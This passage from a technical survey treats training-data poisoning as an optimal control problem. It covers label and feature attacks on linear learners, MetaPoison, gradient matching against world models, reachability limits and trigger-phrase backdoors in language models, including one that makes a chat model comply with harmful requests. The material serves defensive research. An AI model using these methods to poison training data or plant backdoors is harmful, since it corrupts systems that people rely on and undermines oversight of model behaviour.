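so a = 0 leaves the labels clean and a = 1 substitutes the target's. The running cost has two parts, the squared distance between the student's predictions and the target's, and a charge proportional to Ca². A low C means that changes are cheap and the attack is strong. Margiotta and colleagues measure success by the student's relative distance d from the teacher, which is 0 at the teacher and 1 at the target.

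With linear models and very large batches, the randomness averages out and the best attack has an exact steady state, d = a = 1/(C + 1), where a is the target's share in the mixed labels and d is how far the student has moved from teacher to target, as a fraction of the whole distance. This result follows from the Pontryagin conditions, but it can also be derived more simply. Labels mixed in proportion a are exactly those of a linear model a fraction a of the way from teacher to target, so a constant a brings the student to d = a. The attacker's objective per step is then proportional to Ca² + (1 − a)², which is smallest at a = 1/(C + 1).

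The student therefore moves smoothly as the attack gets stronger, but its accuracy does not. Suppose the target is the teacher with every sign reversed, so that the attacker wants every item misclassified. The student's weights are then (1 − 2d) times the teacher's. At C = 1.1, d is 0.476 and the student classifies everything correctly. At C = 0.9, d is 0.526 and it gets everything wrong. (The paper's printed formula for accuracy has these two cases the wrong way round, but its derivation and experiments agree with this order.)

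The drop is sharp because all the items change sign at the same value of d. If the target disagreed with the teacher on only some items, the items would change sign at different values of d for a linear student, and its accuracy would fall more gradually.

Small batches help the attacker. Margiotta and colleagues found no exact optimum for them, so they analysed a greedy attacker, which weighs the cost of the current change against the expected harm at the next step. For normally distributed inputs and batches of size P, the average student settles at

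d = 1 / (1 + C·P/(P + 2))

At C = 1 this gives 0.75 for single items and 0.55 for batches of ten, compared with 0.5 in the limit. With single items, the attacker can make large changes where they move the student most and smaller ones elsewhere, whereas a single value of a for a whole batch must suit every item in it. Choosing a separately for each item removes the disadvantage of large batches. An attacker who reaches only a fraction ρ of the items in a large batch, and does not account for the clean items, acts as if C were replaced by C/ρ. At ρ = ½ the drop in accuracy would therefore move from C = 1 to C = 0.5.

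In simulations with linear students and single items, the greedy attacker's cost was only slightly above that of a clairvoyant attacker who knew the whole stream. Margiotta and colleagues helped the greedy attacker by calibrating how heavily it weighted the next step's harm. For a linear student with large batches, the right weight is roughly the number of updates the student takes to forget its past. Zhang and colleagues did not calibrate their greedy attacker this way, and in their feature attacks it did little better than no attack.

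The experiments on real images used two tasks, telling handwritten 1s from 7s and cats from dogs. For the digits, the victims were logistic regression and LeNet, a small convolutional network, and both updated all their parameters. For the cats and dogs, the victims were VGG11 and ResNet18, two larger networks. Accuracy collapsed in all four models once C fell below a critical value, and smaller batches made the attacks more effective, as the linear theory predicts.

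The results for the larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet18, are weaker evidence than they might seem because only the last layer of each was learning during the attack. That layer had ten inputs and one output, so the attacker was steering a nearly linear learner on top of a fixed network. LeNet was the only deep network that trained in full, and its results come from single runs because calibrating the attack took so long. None of the victims had a defence.

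## The shortest training sequence for a least-squares learner

Online least squares stops being an LQR problem once the attacker chooses the features as well as the labels. *An Optimal Control Approach to Sequential Machine Teaching* uses this learner as its case study. A controller with full knowledge of the learner feeds it items with ‖x‖ ≤ R_x and |y| ≤ R_y until the learner's weights equal the target w*. The controller minimises the number of items, T, which makes this a time-optimal control problem. The running cost is 1 per step, and the terminal cost is infinite everywhere except at w*.

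The paper describes the controller as a teacher, but a poisoner who writes the whole training sequence faces the same problem.

### What one item can do

Each item moves the weights by η(y − w·x)x, so the feature vector x appears twice, in the prediction error and as the direction of the move. With w = (1, 0), η = 0.1 and both bounds equal to 1, as in all the paper's experiments, an item with features (a, 0) and label y changes the first weight by 0.1(y − a)a.

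To push the weight away from zero, the attacker should use the label 1, which moves the weight by 0.1(1 − a)a. This is zero at a = 0, where the item has no feature to learn from, and at a = 1, where the prediction is already correct. The largest move is only 0.025, at a = ½. To pull the weight towards zero, the attacker can use a = 1 with the label −1. The error is then −2 and the weight moves by 0.2, eight times as far.

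The difference comes from the limit on labels. The weights grow only if the label is larger than the prediction, and large weights make large predictions, so the attacker has to shrink the features to keep the prediction below the label. For small η, one item changes ‖w‖² by about 2η(y − w·x)(w·x), which is at most η/2. At η = 0.01, taking the weights from norm 1 to norm 2 therefore takes about 600 items, while taking them from norm 2 back to norm 1 takes about 41.

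Moving the weights sideways is much easier. The item x = (0, 1), y = 1 moves them by 0.1 at right angles to their current direction. The item x = (0.5, 0.87) with the same label moves them outwards by 0.025 and sideways by 0.043, so an attacker who is pushing outwards can also turn the weights without losing any outward movement.

The one-step reachable set contains every point that a single permitted item can produce. When plotted for two weights, it usually extends much further from the current w towards the origin than away from it. Over several steps, every point reached so far becomes the start of a new one-step set. Starting from norm 1, an attacker with 100 items at η = 0.01 can bring the learner to the origin but cannot raise the norm above about 1.22.

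Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, apply the same idea to neural networks trained on perturbed data. They regard the exact reachable set as intractable for all but the simplest models, so they enclose it in a simpler shape, such as a box with lower and upper limits for each parameter. If the data order, starting point and training settings are fixed, the box is guaranteed to contain every model the attacker could produce, but it may also contain many that no attack could produce.

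### Why greedy steps stall

A greedy attacker picks the item that brings the weights closest to w* in one step. Liu and colleagues proposed this method for teaching in 2017, and it was the best earlier attempt at the problem.

Suppose the weights start at (0, 1) and the target is (1, 0), with η = 0.1. The first greedy item takes the weights to roughly (0.10, 0.84). The second weight falls by 0.16 while the first rises by only 0.10, because inward moves are easy and reduce the distance to the target. But the norm drops from 1 to 0.85, and the target has norm 1, so the attacker must later increase the norm again by moving the weights outward, the direction in which each item moves them least. The greedy sequence takes 21 steps, and the best one found takes 14.

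With η = 0.01, *An Optimal Control Approach to Sequential Machine Teaching* reports 219 steps for the greedy method, 172 for a rule that always moves in a straight line towards the target, and 151 for the optimal sequence. If the attacker instead keeps each feature vector at right angles to the current weights, with length 1 and label 1, the weights travel around a circle. A quarter of the circle takes about 157 steps, fewer than either heuristic. Staying on the circle rules out a more direct path, but the attacker doesn't have to rebuild lost norm.

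The same weakness appears when the controller adjusts training settings instead of data. Mignacco and Mori (2025), in *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning*, note that choosing settings to reduce the error as much as possible at each step can improve greatly on constant settings, but does not in general give the best final performance.

### The Pontryagin conditions for this learner

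The analysis is easier in continuous time. If η is very small, the weights change almost smoothly, and one unit of time corresponds to 1/η steps. A path that takes 1.52 units then needs about 152 items at η = 0.01. Writing ẇ for the rate of change of w, the conditions for an optimal path are:

- The path starts at w(0) and ends at w*.
- The weights follow ẇ = (y − w·x)x.
- The co-state follows ṗ = (p·x)x.
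- At every moment, the item (x, y) makes (y − w·x)(p·x) as small as the bounds allow.
- That smallest value is always −1.

The co-state p is the gradient of the remaining time with respect to the weights, so a small shift of the weights in the direction of p delays arrival most. The quantity (y − w·x)(p·x) equals p·ẇ, the rate at which the remaining time changes. Under the fourth condition, the attacker therefore uses the item that reduces the remaining time fastest. Under the fifth, the remaining time must fall by exactly one unit for each unit of time that passes.

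In continuous time, the greedy attacker solves the same minimisation with w − w* in place of p. Its mistake is to use the distance to w* as a stand-in for the time needed to reach it, which would be harmless if the weights could move equally fast in every direction.

The third condition describes how the value of a shift changes over the training sequence. Each item partly erases earlier shifts along its feature vector x, just as the first label in the two-item example lost 40% of its influence. A shift in that direction therefore matters less the earlier it happens, and p changes only along x.

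Unlike in the oven problem, the end of the path is fixed, so the co-state p has no boundary condition at either end. A solver has to find a starting value of p that makes the weights reach w*.

### The label can stay at its bound

The expression (y − w·x)(p·x) is linear in y, so its smallest value occurs at y = R_y or y = −R_y. Reversing the signs of both x and y leaves the update unchanged, so the attacker can use y = R_y throughout.

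The result also holds for the original discrete learner, for any item and not only the best ones. Given an item (x, y), the attacker looks for a number a between −1 and 1 such that features ax with label R_y produce the same update. That requires

(w·x)a² − R_y·a + (y − w·x) = 0

At a = −1 the left side is R_y + y, which is never negative, and at a = 1 it is y − R_y, which is never positive, so it must equal zero for some a in [−1, 1]. For example, at w = (1, 0) the item x = (1, 0), y = 0 has the same effect as x = (−0.618, 0), y = 1.

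An attacker who can choose features freely can therefore give every training item the same label without lengthening the sequence. The attacker then only has to choose the features x that minimise (R_y − w·x)(p·x).

### Five regimes

The answer depends on how the weights and the co-state line up, and the paper sorts the possibilities into five regimes. With both bounds equal to 1 and the label fixed at 1, they are:

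| Regime | Weights and co-state | Best features | Course of the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | w = 0 | length 1, opposite to p | leaves the origin and enters III |
| II | p points the same way as w | length 1, opposite to w | heads straight for the origin and enters I |
| III | p points opposite to w, ‖w‖ ≤ ½ | length 1, along w | heads straight out and enters IV |
| IV | p points opposite to w, ‖w‖ > ½ | any permitted x with w·x = ½ | ‖w‖² grows by ½ per unit of time until the end |
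| V | p and w are not parallel | length 1, in the plane of p and w | stays in V throughout |

For other bounds, the threshold between III and IV is R_y/(2R_x).

In regimes II to IV the co-state is parallel to the weights, so the remaining time depends, for the moment, only on the size of the weights. In regime IV, for example, the norm grows at its maximum rate regardless of the part of x perpendicular to the weights, so the attacker can turn the weights, up to a limit, without adding time. A learner at norm ½ needs 1.5 units of time to reach norm 1, and in that time the attacker can turn its weights by up to about 39° in either direction. Every norm-1 target within that range takes equally long to reach, and most can be reached by many equally short sequences.

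Regime V has no formula for the best item, but a search over a single angle can find it. The slope is zero at no more than four points.

### Why two dimensions are enough

Even if a learner has thousands of weights, some optimal path always lies in a plane through the origin. The proof considers each regime in turn.

In regime V, the best x lies in the plane of w and p. Any component of x perpendicular to that plane contributes nothing to w·x or p·x, so it cannot reduce the quantity the attacker is minimising, and it uses up some of the permitted length R_x that the component in the plane could use. Since ẇ and ṗ are both parallel to x, the weights and the co-state stay in the plane.

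Regimes I, II and III only move the weights along a line. In regime IV the best x is not unique, so the attacker could move the weights out of the plane. But their norm grows at the same rate either way, so the attacker can replace any path that leaves the plane with one that stays in it and takes the same time. This path turns as sharply as possible until the weights point in the target's direction, then goes straight outward.

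If w(0) and w* are not parallel, the plane must be the one containing both. Working in this plane reduces a search over sequences of feature vectors with thousands of entries to a search over pairs of numbers.

The argument relies on the limit ‖x‖ ≤ R_x being the same in every direction. If each feature has its own range, as with word frequencies or sensor readings, this symmetry is lost and the best path may leave the plane. The theorem also concerns the continuous problem, but the paper uses the plane in its discrete calculations too.

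Mignacco and Mori obtain a comparable reduction for two-layer networks by a different method. When the inputs are random and very high-dimensional, a few averages, such as the overlap between the network's weights and those of the model that generated the labels, are enough to predict how training proceeds. They apply the Pontryagin conditions to these averages. Their controller sets quantities such as the learning rate or the difficulty of the examples, but it does not design individual examples.

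### Candidates, not solutions

The paper solves the conditions by shooting, which means guessing p(0), solving the equations forward, and correcting the guess based on where the weights end up. In the plane, the search is over one angle, because the condition that the minimum equals −1 fixes the length of p once its direction is known.

For a start at (−2, 1) and a target at (1, 0), Lessard, Zhang and Zhu found two starting co-states that lead to the target. One path takes 2.58 units of time and the other 3.26, or about 258 and 326 training items at η = 0.01. Both paths satisfy every condition, because the conditions only compare a path with small or brief departures from it. If a solver found the slower path first, checking the conditions would not reveal the faster one.

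The regimes also allow a third candidate path, which goes straight through the origin. It takes 1.17 units of time to reach the origin, 0.69 to move out to norm ½, and 1.5 to reach norm 1 while turning 27°, for a total of about 3.37. An attacker has to find all the candidates and compare their times, which is feasible when there is one angle to search but much harder when the problem isn't confined to a plane.

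Gu, Dong and colleagues (2024) faced the same gap between necessary and sufficient conditions in *Data Selection via Optimal Control for Language Models*. To select good pre-training text, they used as their control input a weight for each text, fixed for the whole training run. The Pontryagin conditions score a text by how well its gradient lines up with the co-state, which they call a "target vector", summed over training. Taken literally, the conditions give all the weight to the highest-scoring text. Gu and colleagues point out that this does not make that text alone the best training set, and they instead shifted the weights slightly towards the high-scoring texts. They did this in a single pass on a small proxy model, then trained a scorer to extend the results to a larger corpus. A model with 1.7 billion parameters learned about twice as fast on the selected text. The approximate solution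 was evidently useful, but nobody knows how far it was from the optimum.

### What the optimal sequences achieve

Lessard, Zhang and Zhu compared the three methods on four tasks with η = 0.01. Each task requires turning the weights by 90° and halving their norm.

| Start and target | Optimal | Straight line | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) to (0, 1) | 148 | 161 | 233 |
| (4, 0) to (0, 2) | 221 | 330 | 721 |
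| (8, 0) to (0, 4) | 292 | 867 | 2,667 |
| (16, 0) to (0, 8) | 346 | 2,849 | 10,581 |

The paper describes these tasks as doubling the norm, but it seems to have swapped the starts and targets. Doubling the norm from 1 to 2 takes about 600 steps, so a sequence of 148 could not do it. With the tasks as shown here, the straight-line rule, which can be worked out by hand, gives lengths within three steps of all four printed ones.

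The same calculation shows where the straight line loses time. In the last task, the path is 17.9 units long, and the rule takes almost nine tenths of its steps on the final 3.1 units, where the line leads away from the origin. The greedy method loses more time. If it lets the norm fall to 4, raising it back to 8 alone takes about 9,600 steps.

For large weights, the length of the straight-line training sequence grows with the square of the distance, while the optimal sequence's length levels off. Far from the origin, the label is negligible compared with the prediction, so each update scales with the weights. Halving the weights while rotating them 90° therefore takes about 425 steps, whatever their initial size.

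Planning helps less when the target is closer to the origin. On the paper's three tasks with the target (1, 0), the straight line needed between 8% and 18% more steps than the optimal sequence. An attacker with such a target might reasonably settle for the straight line, which requires no solver.

To find the optimal length, a search tries different values of T and narrows them down to the smallest that works. For each T, a solver looks for feature vectors that bring the learner exactly to w* in T steps. The computation slows as η shrinks because the sequence gets longer and each item adds variables. For the starting point (−1.5, 0.5), it took 0.012 seconds on a laptop at η = 0.4 (6 steps) and 310 seconds at η = 0.001 (2,570 steps).

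A second solver works on the continuous problem and represents the path by about 100 points, regardless of η. It took between 2 and 4 seconds on each task. Dividing the path's duration by η gives a good estimate of the number of items. For the start (−1.5, 0.5), a duration of 2.59 corresponds to 2,590 steps, within 1% of the discrete result. Extracting the items themselves from the continuous solution is not trivial.

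The discrete lengths have not been proven minimal either. For the task from (0, 1) at η = 0.001, the paper gives 1,499 steps in one place and 1,515 in another. The solver searches locally and stops within a numerical tolerance, so small differences like this are unsurprising.

Both solvers produce open-loop sequences, so small numerical errors accumulate as the learner works through the items, and its weights drift from the planned path. As future work, Lessard, Zhang and Zhu suggest computing the path once and then keeping the learner near it with model predictive control, which replans a few steps ahead after every item.

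## Why exact solutions are scarce for nonlinear learners

For the least-squares learner, finding a shortest training sequence reduced to finding a single starting angle, because some optimal path always lies in a plane. Most nonlinear learners lack this simplification. Several separate problems then arise, and fixing one often leaves the others.

### Too many states for a table

When the learner's update is nonlinear, the lowest remaining cost J is usually no longer quadratic in the state, so dynamic programming has to tabulate it over a grid of states. Even a crude grid with ten cells per parameter has ten billion cells for a learner with ten parameters. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) attacks a small network for reading handwritten digits that has more than 450,000 parameters. For that network,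 the number of cells in the same kind of grid would have more than 450,000 digits.

### Plans that only look optimal

A solver can avoid building a dynamic-programming table by optimizing a single trajectory. It treats the data and the learner's parameters as unknowns and the learner's update rule as a set of equality constraints. This problem is convex only if the constraints are linear in those unknowns, and a learner's update rule is rarely linear.

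In the earlier feature attack on the gradient learner, a feature value x moved the parameter from 1 to 1 + 0.5x − 0.1x². Both x = 0 and x = 5 leave the parameter at 1, but their midpoint, x = 2.5, moves it to 1.625. The problem is therefore not convex, because in a convex problem the midpoint of two plans that satisfy the constraints also satisfies them.

Now suppose the clean value is x = 2 and the attacker wants w = 1.4, at a cost of 1,000(w − 1.4)² + (x − 2)². The slope of this cost is zero at three values of x:

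- near x = 1, where the cost is about 1
- near x = 4, where the cost is about 4
- near x = 2.5, where the cost is about 51

The points near x = 1, 2.5 and 4 all satisfy the Pontryagin conditions, but only the one near 1 is optimal. A solver that starts at x = 5 and moves downhill in small steps will stop near 4, where the objective value is four times as high as at the optimum. The point near 2.5 is a local maximum, and its objective value is higher than the 40 that results from leaving the item alone.

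With one item, the attacker can compare the candidate solutions. Ten independent copies of this problem have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 local minima. In a real learner, all the items affect the same parameters, so the attacker can't optimize each one separately.

### Long training runs

A solver that keeps the trajectory explicit has every parameter at every step as an unknown. If the digit network trained for 100,000 steps, that would be 45 billion unknowns, each with its own constraint. (The least-squares solver slowed down for the same reason as η shrank.)

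The attacker can eliminate these unknowns by simulating the training and optimising only the data. But the backward pass that computes the gradient requires the parameters from every training step. They take up about 180 gigabytes at four bytes per number, and the attacker has to recompute them after each adjustment to the data.

### One dataset, several trained models

Optimal control assumes that a state and an input determine the next state. A batch learner can violate this assumption because several models may minimise the same training loss, so Zhu writes the learner's dynamics with a membership sign, f(u(0)) ∈ argmin.

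For example, suppose an unregularised least-squares learner is trained on one item, x = (1, 1) with label 2. Every weight vector whose entries sum to 2 fits it perfectly. Gradient descent from (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), and from (2, −2) it ends at (3, −1). For a new item (0, 1), the first model predicts 1 and the second predicts −1. Whether an attacker who wants a positive prediction succeeds therefore depends on where training started.

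f becomes a function again if its inputs include the starting weights and the order of the data. The attacker then has to know both, but they are usually chosen at random when a network is trained.

### What is proved and what is only observed

Bilevel problems are NP-hard even when every objective and constraint is linear, so a fast method for solving all of them would also solve many other problems that have no known fast method. They are hard because even linear bilevel problems can contain yes-or-no choices, and combinations of many such choices are a standard source of hard problems. For example, suppose the leader chooses a number a between 0 and 1, and the follower then chooses the largest z that exceeds neither a nor 1 − a. If the leader's objective penalizes z heavily enough, the leader has to choose a = 0 or a = 1.

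This theorem concerns the worst case over all bilevel problems, so it does not imply that any particular learner is hard to poison. Label attacks on ridge regression, for example, are bilevel problems with an explicit solution. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* also mentions proofs of strong computational barriers in learning theory, but those barriers apply to a learner trying to stay accurate on corrupted data, not to the attacker.

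The remaining evidence that exact solutions are hard to find comes from experience with solvers. The global solver that certified none of its 128 attacks on logistic regression within an hour might have succeeded in a week. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, call the full bilevel problem intractable for deep networks, and Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, say the same for models that predict an agent's surroundings. Both are describing how much computation the problem requires, but neither paper proves a lower bound on that amount.

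### Differentiating through training

Attackers of neural networks therefore look for a usable gradient instead of an exact solution. The implicit derivative that Mei and Zhu used takes time proportional to the cube of the number of parameters and memory proportional to the square. For the digit network, the matrix this requires would have about 200 billion entries. Iterative methods avoid building the matrix, but they still need training to have converged accurately, which is rare in deep learning.

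Muñoz-González and colleagues avoided this with back-gradient descent, which needs only a limited number of training steps. To save memory, the backward pass reconstructs earlier parameters by running the updates in reverse instead of storing them.

The algorithm as printed reverses each step using the gradient at the later parameters, so it recovers the earlier parameters only approximately. On the item x = 2, y = 5 with η = 0.1, the toy learner moves from 1 to 1.6, and the reversal brings it back to 1.24 instead of 1. With η = 0.01, the reversal brings it back to 1.002, so the error is tolerable when the learning rate is small.

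Besides reducing accuracy, the method restricts the attacker, who plans against a training run of 60 to 200 steps, adjusts one poisoned item at a time while holding the others fixed, and never changes that item's initial label.

The attack worked well on small models. When the attacker controlled 15% of the training data, the error of two linear spam filters rose to as much as 30%, and that of a network with ten hidden units rose to 25%. Adding ten poisoned images to 1,000 clean ones raised the error of logistic regression from 2% to 4.3% but made no significant difference to the digit network. Muñoz-González and colleagues suggested that deep networks might be more resilient, but said this had not yet been properly evaluated.

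### Looking two steps ahead

Huang and colleagues got much further by considering only the next two training steps each time they adjusted the training images. Unrolling the whole run would have taken about 100,000 steps. Their attacker makes barely visible changes to some of the images, leaves the labels correct, and tries to make the trained network misclassify one chosen test image, for example a bird as a dog.

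*MetaPoison* unrolls only two training steps because, under mild conditions, the error from truncating the derivative shrinks exponentially with the number of unrolled steps, while rounding errors accumulate with every step. The victim's random starting weights and data order are also unknown, and a plan that is exact for one training run tends to fail on the next. *MetaPoison* instead averages the two-step effect over 24 networks at different stages of training, and restarts each network from new random weights when that network reaches the end of its training schedule.

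In control terms, this is a plan with a two-step horizon that has to work from many different states, and it ignores any effect that takes longer to build up. Planning only a short way ahead worked badly for a least-squares learner that had to reach an exact target. Here the attacker only needs the model to misclassify one image, and a great many models do.

The tests used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes. When the attacker altered 1% of them, between 40% and 90% of attacks succeeded, depending on the network and the pair of classes. An older method, which makes the network's internal representation of a poisoned image resemble that of the target image, never succeeded when the victim trained from scratch. Preparing 500 images took about six hours on one graphics processor.

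These rates are averages over ten target images per pair of classes, and Huang and colleagues noticed that some targets were much easier than others. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* argues that such averages hide the worst case for the attacker, and that evaluations should concentrate on the hardest images to poison. This criticism is fair because an attacker usually has a particular image in mind.

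### Matching gradients

An attacker can also avoid unrolling training by working out which direction the parameters should move in, then choosing data whose training gradient points the same way. Geiping and colleagues developed this method for image classifiers, and Hu and colleagues applied it to world models, which are learned simulators that an agent uses to predict the results of its actions and plan.

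In the attack studied by Hu and colleagues, the victim has already learned from a million recorded transitions (each a state, an action and the next state) and continues training on 5,000 new ones. The attacker may falsify the next state in up to 10% of the new transitions. Solving the problem directly would require choosing which records to change and how, while predicting how the model and the agent's plans would respond. Hu and colleagues instead split the problem into two stages.

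1. Find a target model that leads the agent to plan badly but still predicts the environment fairly well.
2. Select the records that disagree most with the target model, and alter them until the training gradient lines up with the direction from the current model to the target. A penalty keeps each alteration about as large as the clean model's ordinary prediction errors.

The second stage compares gradients only at the starting parameters, so the attack can't adjust if the right direction changes during training. The first stage also doesn't account for how easily data can produce the target, a weakness it shares with the decoy parameters of the KKT attack.

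The drawback of this is apparent in a comparison with an attacker who overwrites the model directly. The table gives the agent's average reward in four simulated tasks.

| Task | No attack | Random perturbations | Gradient matching | Direct overwrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid walking | 868 | 826 | 775 | 307 |
| Dog running | 637 | 607 | 478 | 270 |
| Cheetah running | 838 | 830 | 806 | 389 |
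| Robot arm pushing | 1,784 | 1,476 | 1,641 | 1,464 |

Gradient matching did about 43% as much damage as overwriting in the dog task, and only 7% as much in the cheetah task. In the pushing task, random perturbations did more damage than the optimised ones.

These figures come from settings that favour concealment. A weaker penalty on alterations makes the attack more harmful but easier to detect. On the pushing task, a detector that accumulates prediction errors scored 0.51 against the concealed version (0.5 is guessing) and 0.86 against a version with a much weaker penalty. The main experiments also assume that the attacker knows the victim's architecture, starting weights and training loss.

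### Which models data can produce

Part of the gap between poisoning and overwriting would remain even with unlimited computation, because an attacker who can poison only a small share of the dataset may have no choice of poison that produces the target.

*Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* defines a target w* as reachable with a poisoned share ρ if some set of poison satisfies

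(1 − ρ) × (average clean gradient at w*) + ρ × (average poison gradient at w*) = 0

The poisoned data must cancel the clean data's pull away from the target. For least squares, any share of poisoned items is enough if their labels can take any value. For example, if 100 clean items all have x = 1 and y = 1 and the target is w = 2, one poisoned item with x = 1 and y = 102 is enough, because it raises the average label to exactly 2.

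Logistic regression is different. If the clean data would shrink the target's weights, the poison has to push them outwards. Only items that the target model already classifies correctly do this, and their push fades as the model becomes more confident. Multiplied by the target's weights, the push of one item is never more than about 0.278. So the number of poisoned items per clean item must be at least

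(w* · average clean gradient at w*) / 0.278

For clean items with x = 1 and label +1, no algorithm can reach w = −2 with fewer than 6.3 poisoned items for each clean one.

The same thing happens to least squares if labels cannot exceed 1 in absolute value. The largest outward push is then ¼, the same limit that made enlarging the weights slow in the shortest-sequence problem. Reaching w = 2 in the example above would take eight poisoned items per clean one.

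The threshold for one target model can overstate how much poisoning an attacker needs to do harm, though. The logistic model w = −0.1 makes the same decisions as w = −2 but needs only about 0.19 poisoned items per clean one. With w = −0.01 the ratio drops below 0.02, although the poisoned features must then be more than a hundred times larger than the clean ones. An attacker who wants wrong decisions therefore does best to target the least confident model that makes them. A limit on feature sizes would prevent this strategy.

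For neural networks the condition is weaker evidence, since a zero gradient does not guarantee that training will end at the target. The gap between poisoning the data and changing the parameters directly is still large in practice. An earlier attack that added 3% poison reduced a convolutional network's accuracy on handwritten digits by 1.1 percentage points, while overwriting the network's parameters reduced it by 24.8 points, with a smaller relative change to the parameters than the poison had caused.

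### How damage grows with the share of poison

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, study how much worse a language model gets at predicting clean text when a share ε of its pre-training text is bad. They measure this by the relative increase in perplexity, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting the next piece of text. In their training runs, the increase roughly followed a power law, C·εᵃ, where the exponent a was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time.

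That is surprising because smooth learners should give a = 2. A small share ε of poison shifts the best parameters by an amount proportional to ε, and the clean loss is flat at its minimum, so the damage grows with the square of the shift. For example, if ones replace a share ε of a stream of zeros, the mean moves to ε and the squared error rises by ε². Halder and colleagues prove that this holds generally when the losses are smooth enough and the clean minimum is well defined, so a fractional exponent must have some other cause.

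The proposed source of the fractional exponent is the combination of rare, very large data points and a learner that clips extreme values. A higher clipping level preserves more of the information in rare clean examples but gives the poison more influence. The best level depends on ε, which produces the fractional exponent.

They work it out in a regression model where each example involves only one of many coordinates. The chance that a clean example is larger than t falls as t^(−q). Two answers come out:

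- If the number of coordinates stays proportional to the number of examples, the damage grows as ε^(q/(q+2)).
- If clean data become plentiful before ε becomes small, it grows as ε^(2 − 2/q).

With q = 2, the exponents are ½ and 1, so cutting the poison to a hundredth cuts the damage to a tenth in the first case and to a hundredth in the second. When data are scarce, a coordinate that receives a poisoned example has too few clean ones to dilute it, whereas when data are plentiful, every coordinate receives some poison but also has many clean examples to outweigh it. Simulations reproduced both exponents for q between 1.5 and 4, and a gradual change between them.

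To extend the analysis to language models, Halder and colleagues approximate the loss near a late checkpoint by a quadratic, which makes gradient training a linear system like those in the LQR problem. After time T, training has covered a fraction 1 − e^(−cT) of the distance to the minimum in a direction with curvature c. At T = 100, it has covered almost all of the distance for c = 0.1 but under 10% for c = 0.001. Stopping early therefore limits movement in flat directions, much as clipping limits large data points.

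This gives a fractional exponent if flat directions are common enough and if training stops around when the poison's growing influence balances the remaining clean error. The evidence for the first condition is a curvature measurement on a model with 168 million parameters. Halder and colleagues acknowledge that the second is an assumption. Their simulations confirm the mathematics of the regression model but don't test whether language models work this way. The theory also treats the poison as given instead of choosing it to do the most damage, so it describes how a linear system responds to an input, not an optimal attack.

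### A fixed number of documents

For backdoors, the proportion of training data that is poisoned matters very little. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They built these documents from a simple template and random text, without optimising them.

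The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest, which saw more than 20 times as much clean text. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when Souly and colleagues trained a model to switch from English to German, and when they poisoned a chat model's fine-tuning to make it comply with harmful requests.

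This can be consistent with thresholds on the poisoned share when the attack uses a trigger. Clean text rarely contains the trigger, so training on it does little to counteract the behaviour the attacker wants. In the reachability condition, the clean gradient is therefore close to zero at the target, and the poisoned share needed to cancel it is also close to zero.

A linear learner shows the effect exactly. Suppose the second feature is 0 in every clean item, so clean items never change the second weight, and each poisoned item has x = (0, 1) and label 5. With η = 0.1, each poisoned item moves the second weight a tenth of the remaining distance to 5, so 22 of them raise it from 0 to about 4.5, however many clean items arrive in between.

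Language models reuse their parameters for many purposes, so the separation can't be this clean. In the language-switching experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Another result fits the linear picture better. When batches contained a high proportion of poisoned examples, the attack needed more of them in total, and Souly and colleagues suspect the model must take a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data.

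### What an optimal attack is worth

An attacker who can place 250 documents in a training set has little reason to solve a control problem, because those documents already install the backdoor. An optimal attacker would therefore need at most 250 documents for the same backdoor. It is an open question whether 100 carefully designed documents could succeed where 100 simple ones failed, and the answer would matter mainly to an attacker with very limited access.

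Optimisation helps more when the attacker has less freedom. The attacker in *MetaPoison* could not change labels or add a trigger to the test image. With one method the attack never succeeded, and with another it succeeded at least 40% of the time. But better optimisation did not always help the world-model attacker, whose targets were sometimes unreachable.

Defenders have more reason to care about optimality, because a failed heuristic attack is poor evidence that a model is safe. In 2017 the best available gradient method hardly affected a deep network, but three years later a cruder approximation succeeded against larger ones. Defenders need a limit that holds for every possible attack, and two methods provide one without finding the optimal attack. Reachability thresholds do so for a single target model, and the boxes that Sosnin and colleagues compute do so for all the models an attacker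 could produce.

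## Planning ahead, learned policies and greedy attacks

The attacker in *MetaPoison* prepares poisoned images before the victim starts training. An attacker on a live data stream sees each item only when it arrives, must alter it before the learner trains on it, and cannot return to it afterwards. Zhang and colleagues formulated this as a stochastic control problem and tested two approximate solution methods.

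### The attacker's decision process

The attacker knows the learner's update rule f and its current parameters, and keeps a record of every clean item so far. It does not know the coming items or the distribution that produces them. This makes the attack a Markov decision process, a control problem where the next state is partly random but depends only on the current state and action. Here z(t) is the clean item that arrives at step t.

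- The state is the pair (w(t), z(t)), the learner's model together with the incoming item.
- The control input u(t) is the altered item that the learner receives.
- The dynamics have two parts. The model follows w(t+1) = f(w(t), u(t)), and z(t+1) is a fresh random draw that the attacker cannot influence.
- The running cost is the size of the alteration plus κ times a measure of how far the model is from what the attacker wants.
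- A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes a cost k steps ahead count γᵏ as much as a cost now. The stream has no last step, so there is no terminal cost.

The state must include the incoming item z because the penalty for sending u depends on z. With the same model, the best attack can alter one item heavily and leave another unchanged.

The lowest expected cost from a state then satisfies a version of the dynamic programming equation:

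J(w, z) = the minimum over u of g(w, z, u) + γ × (the average of J(f(w, u), z′) over the next clean item z′)

The attacker cannot compute that average without knowing the distribution. Zhang and colleagues use the recorded items in place of the distribution and prove a bound on how much worse this can make the attack. J still cannot be stored in a table, so both of their methods avoid computing it exactly.

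### Planning with a solver

The first method is model predictive control (MPC). For each arriving item, the attacker does the following:

1. Add the clean item to the record.
2. Draw an imaginary future from the record, so that there are h items including the present one.
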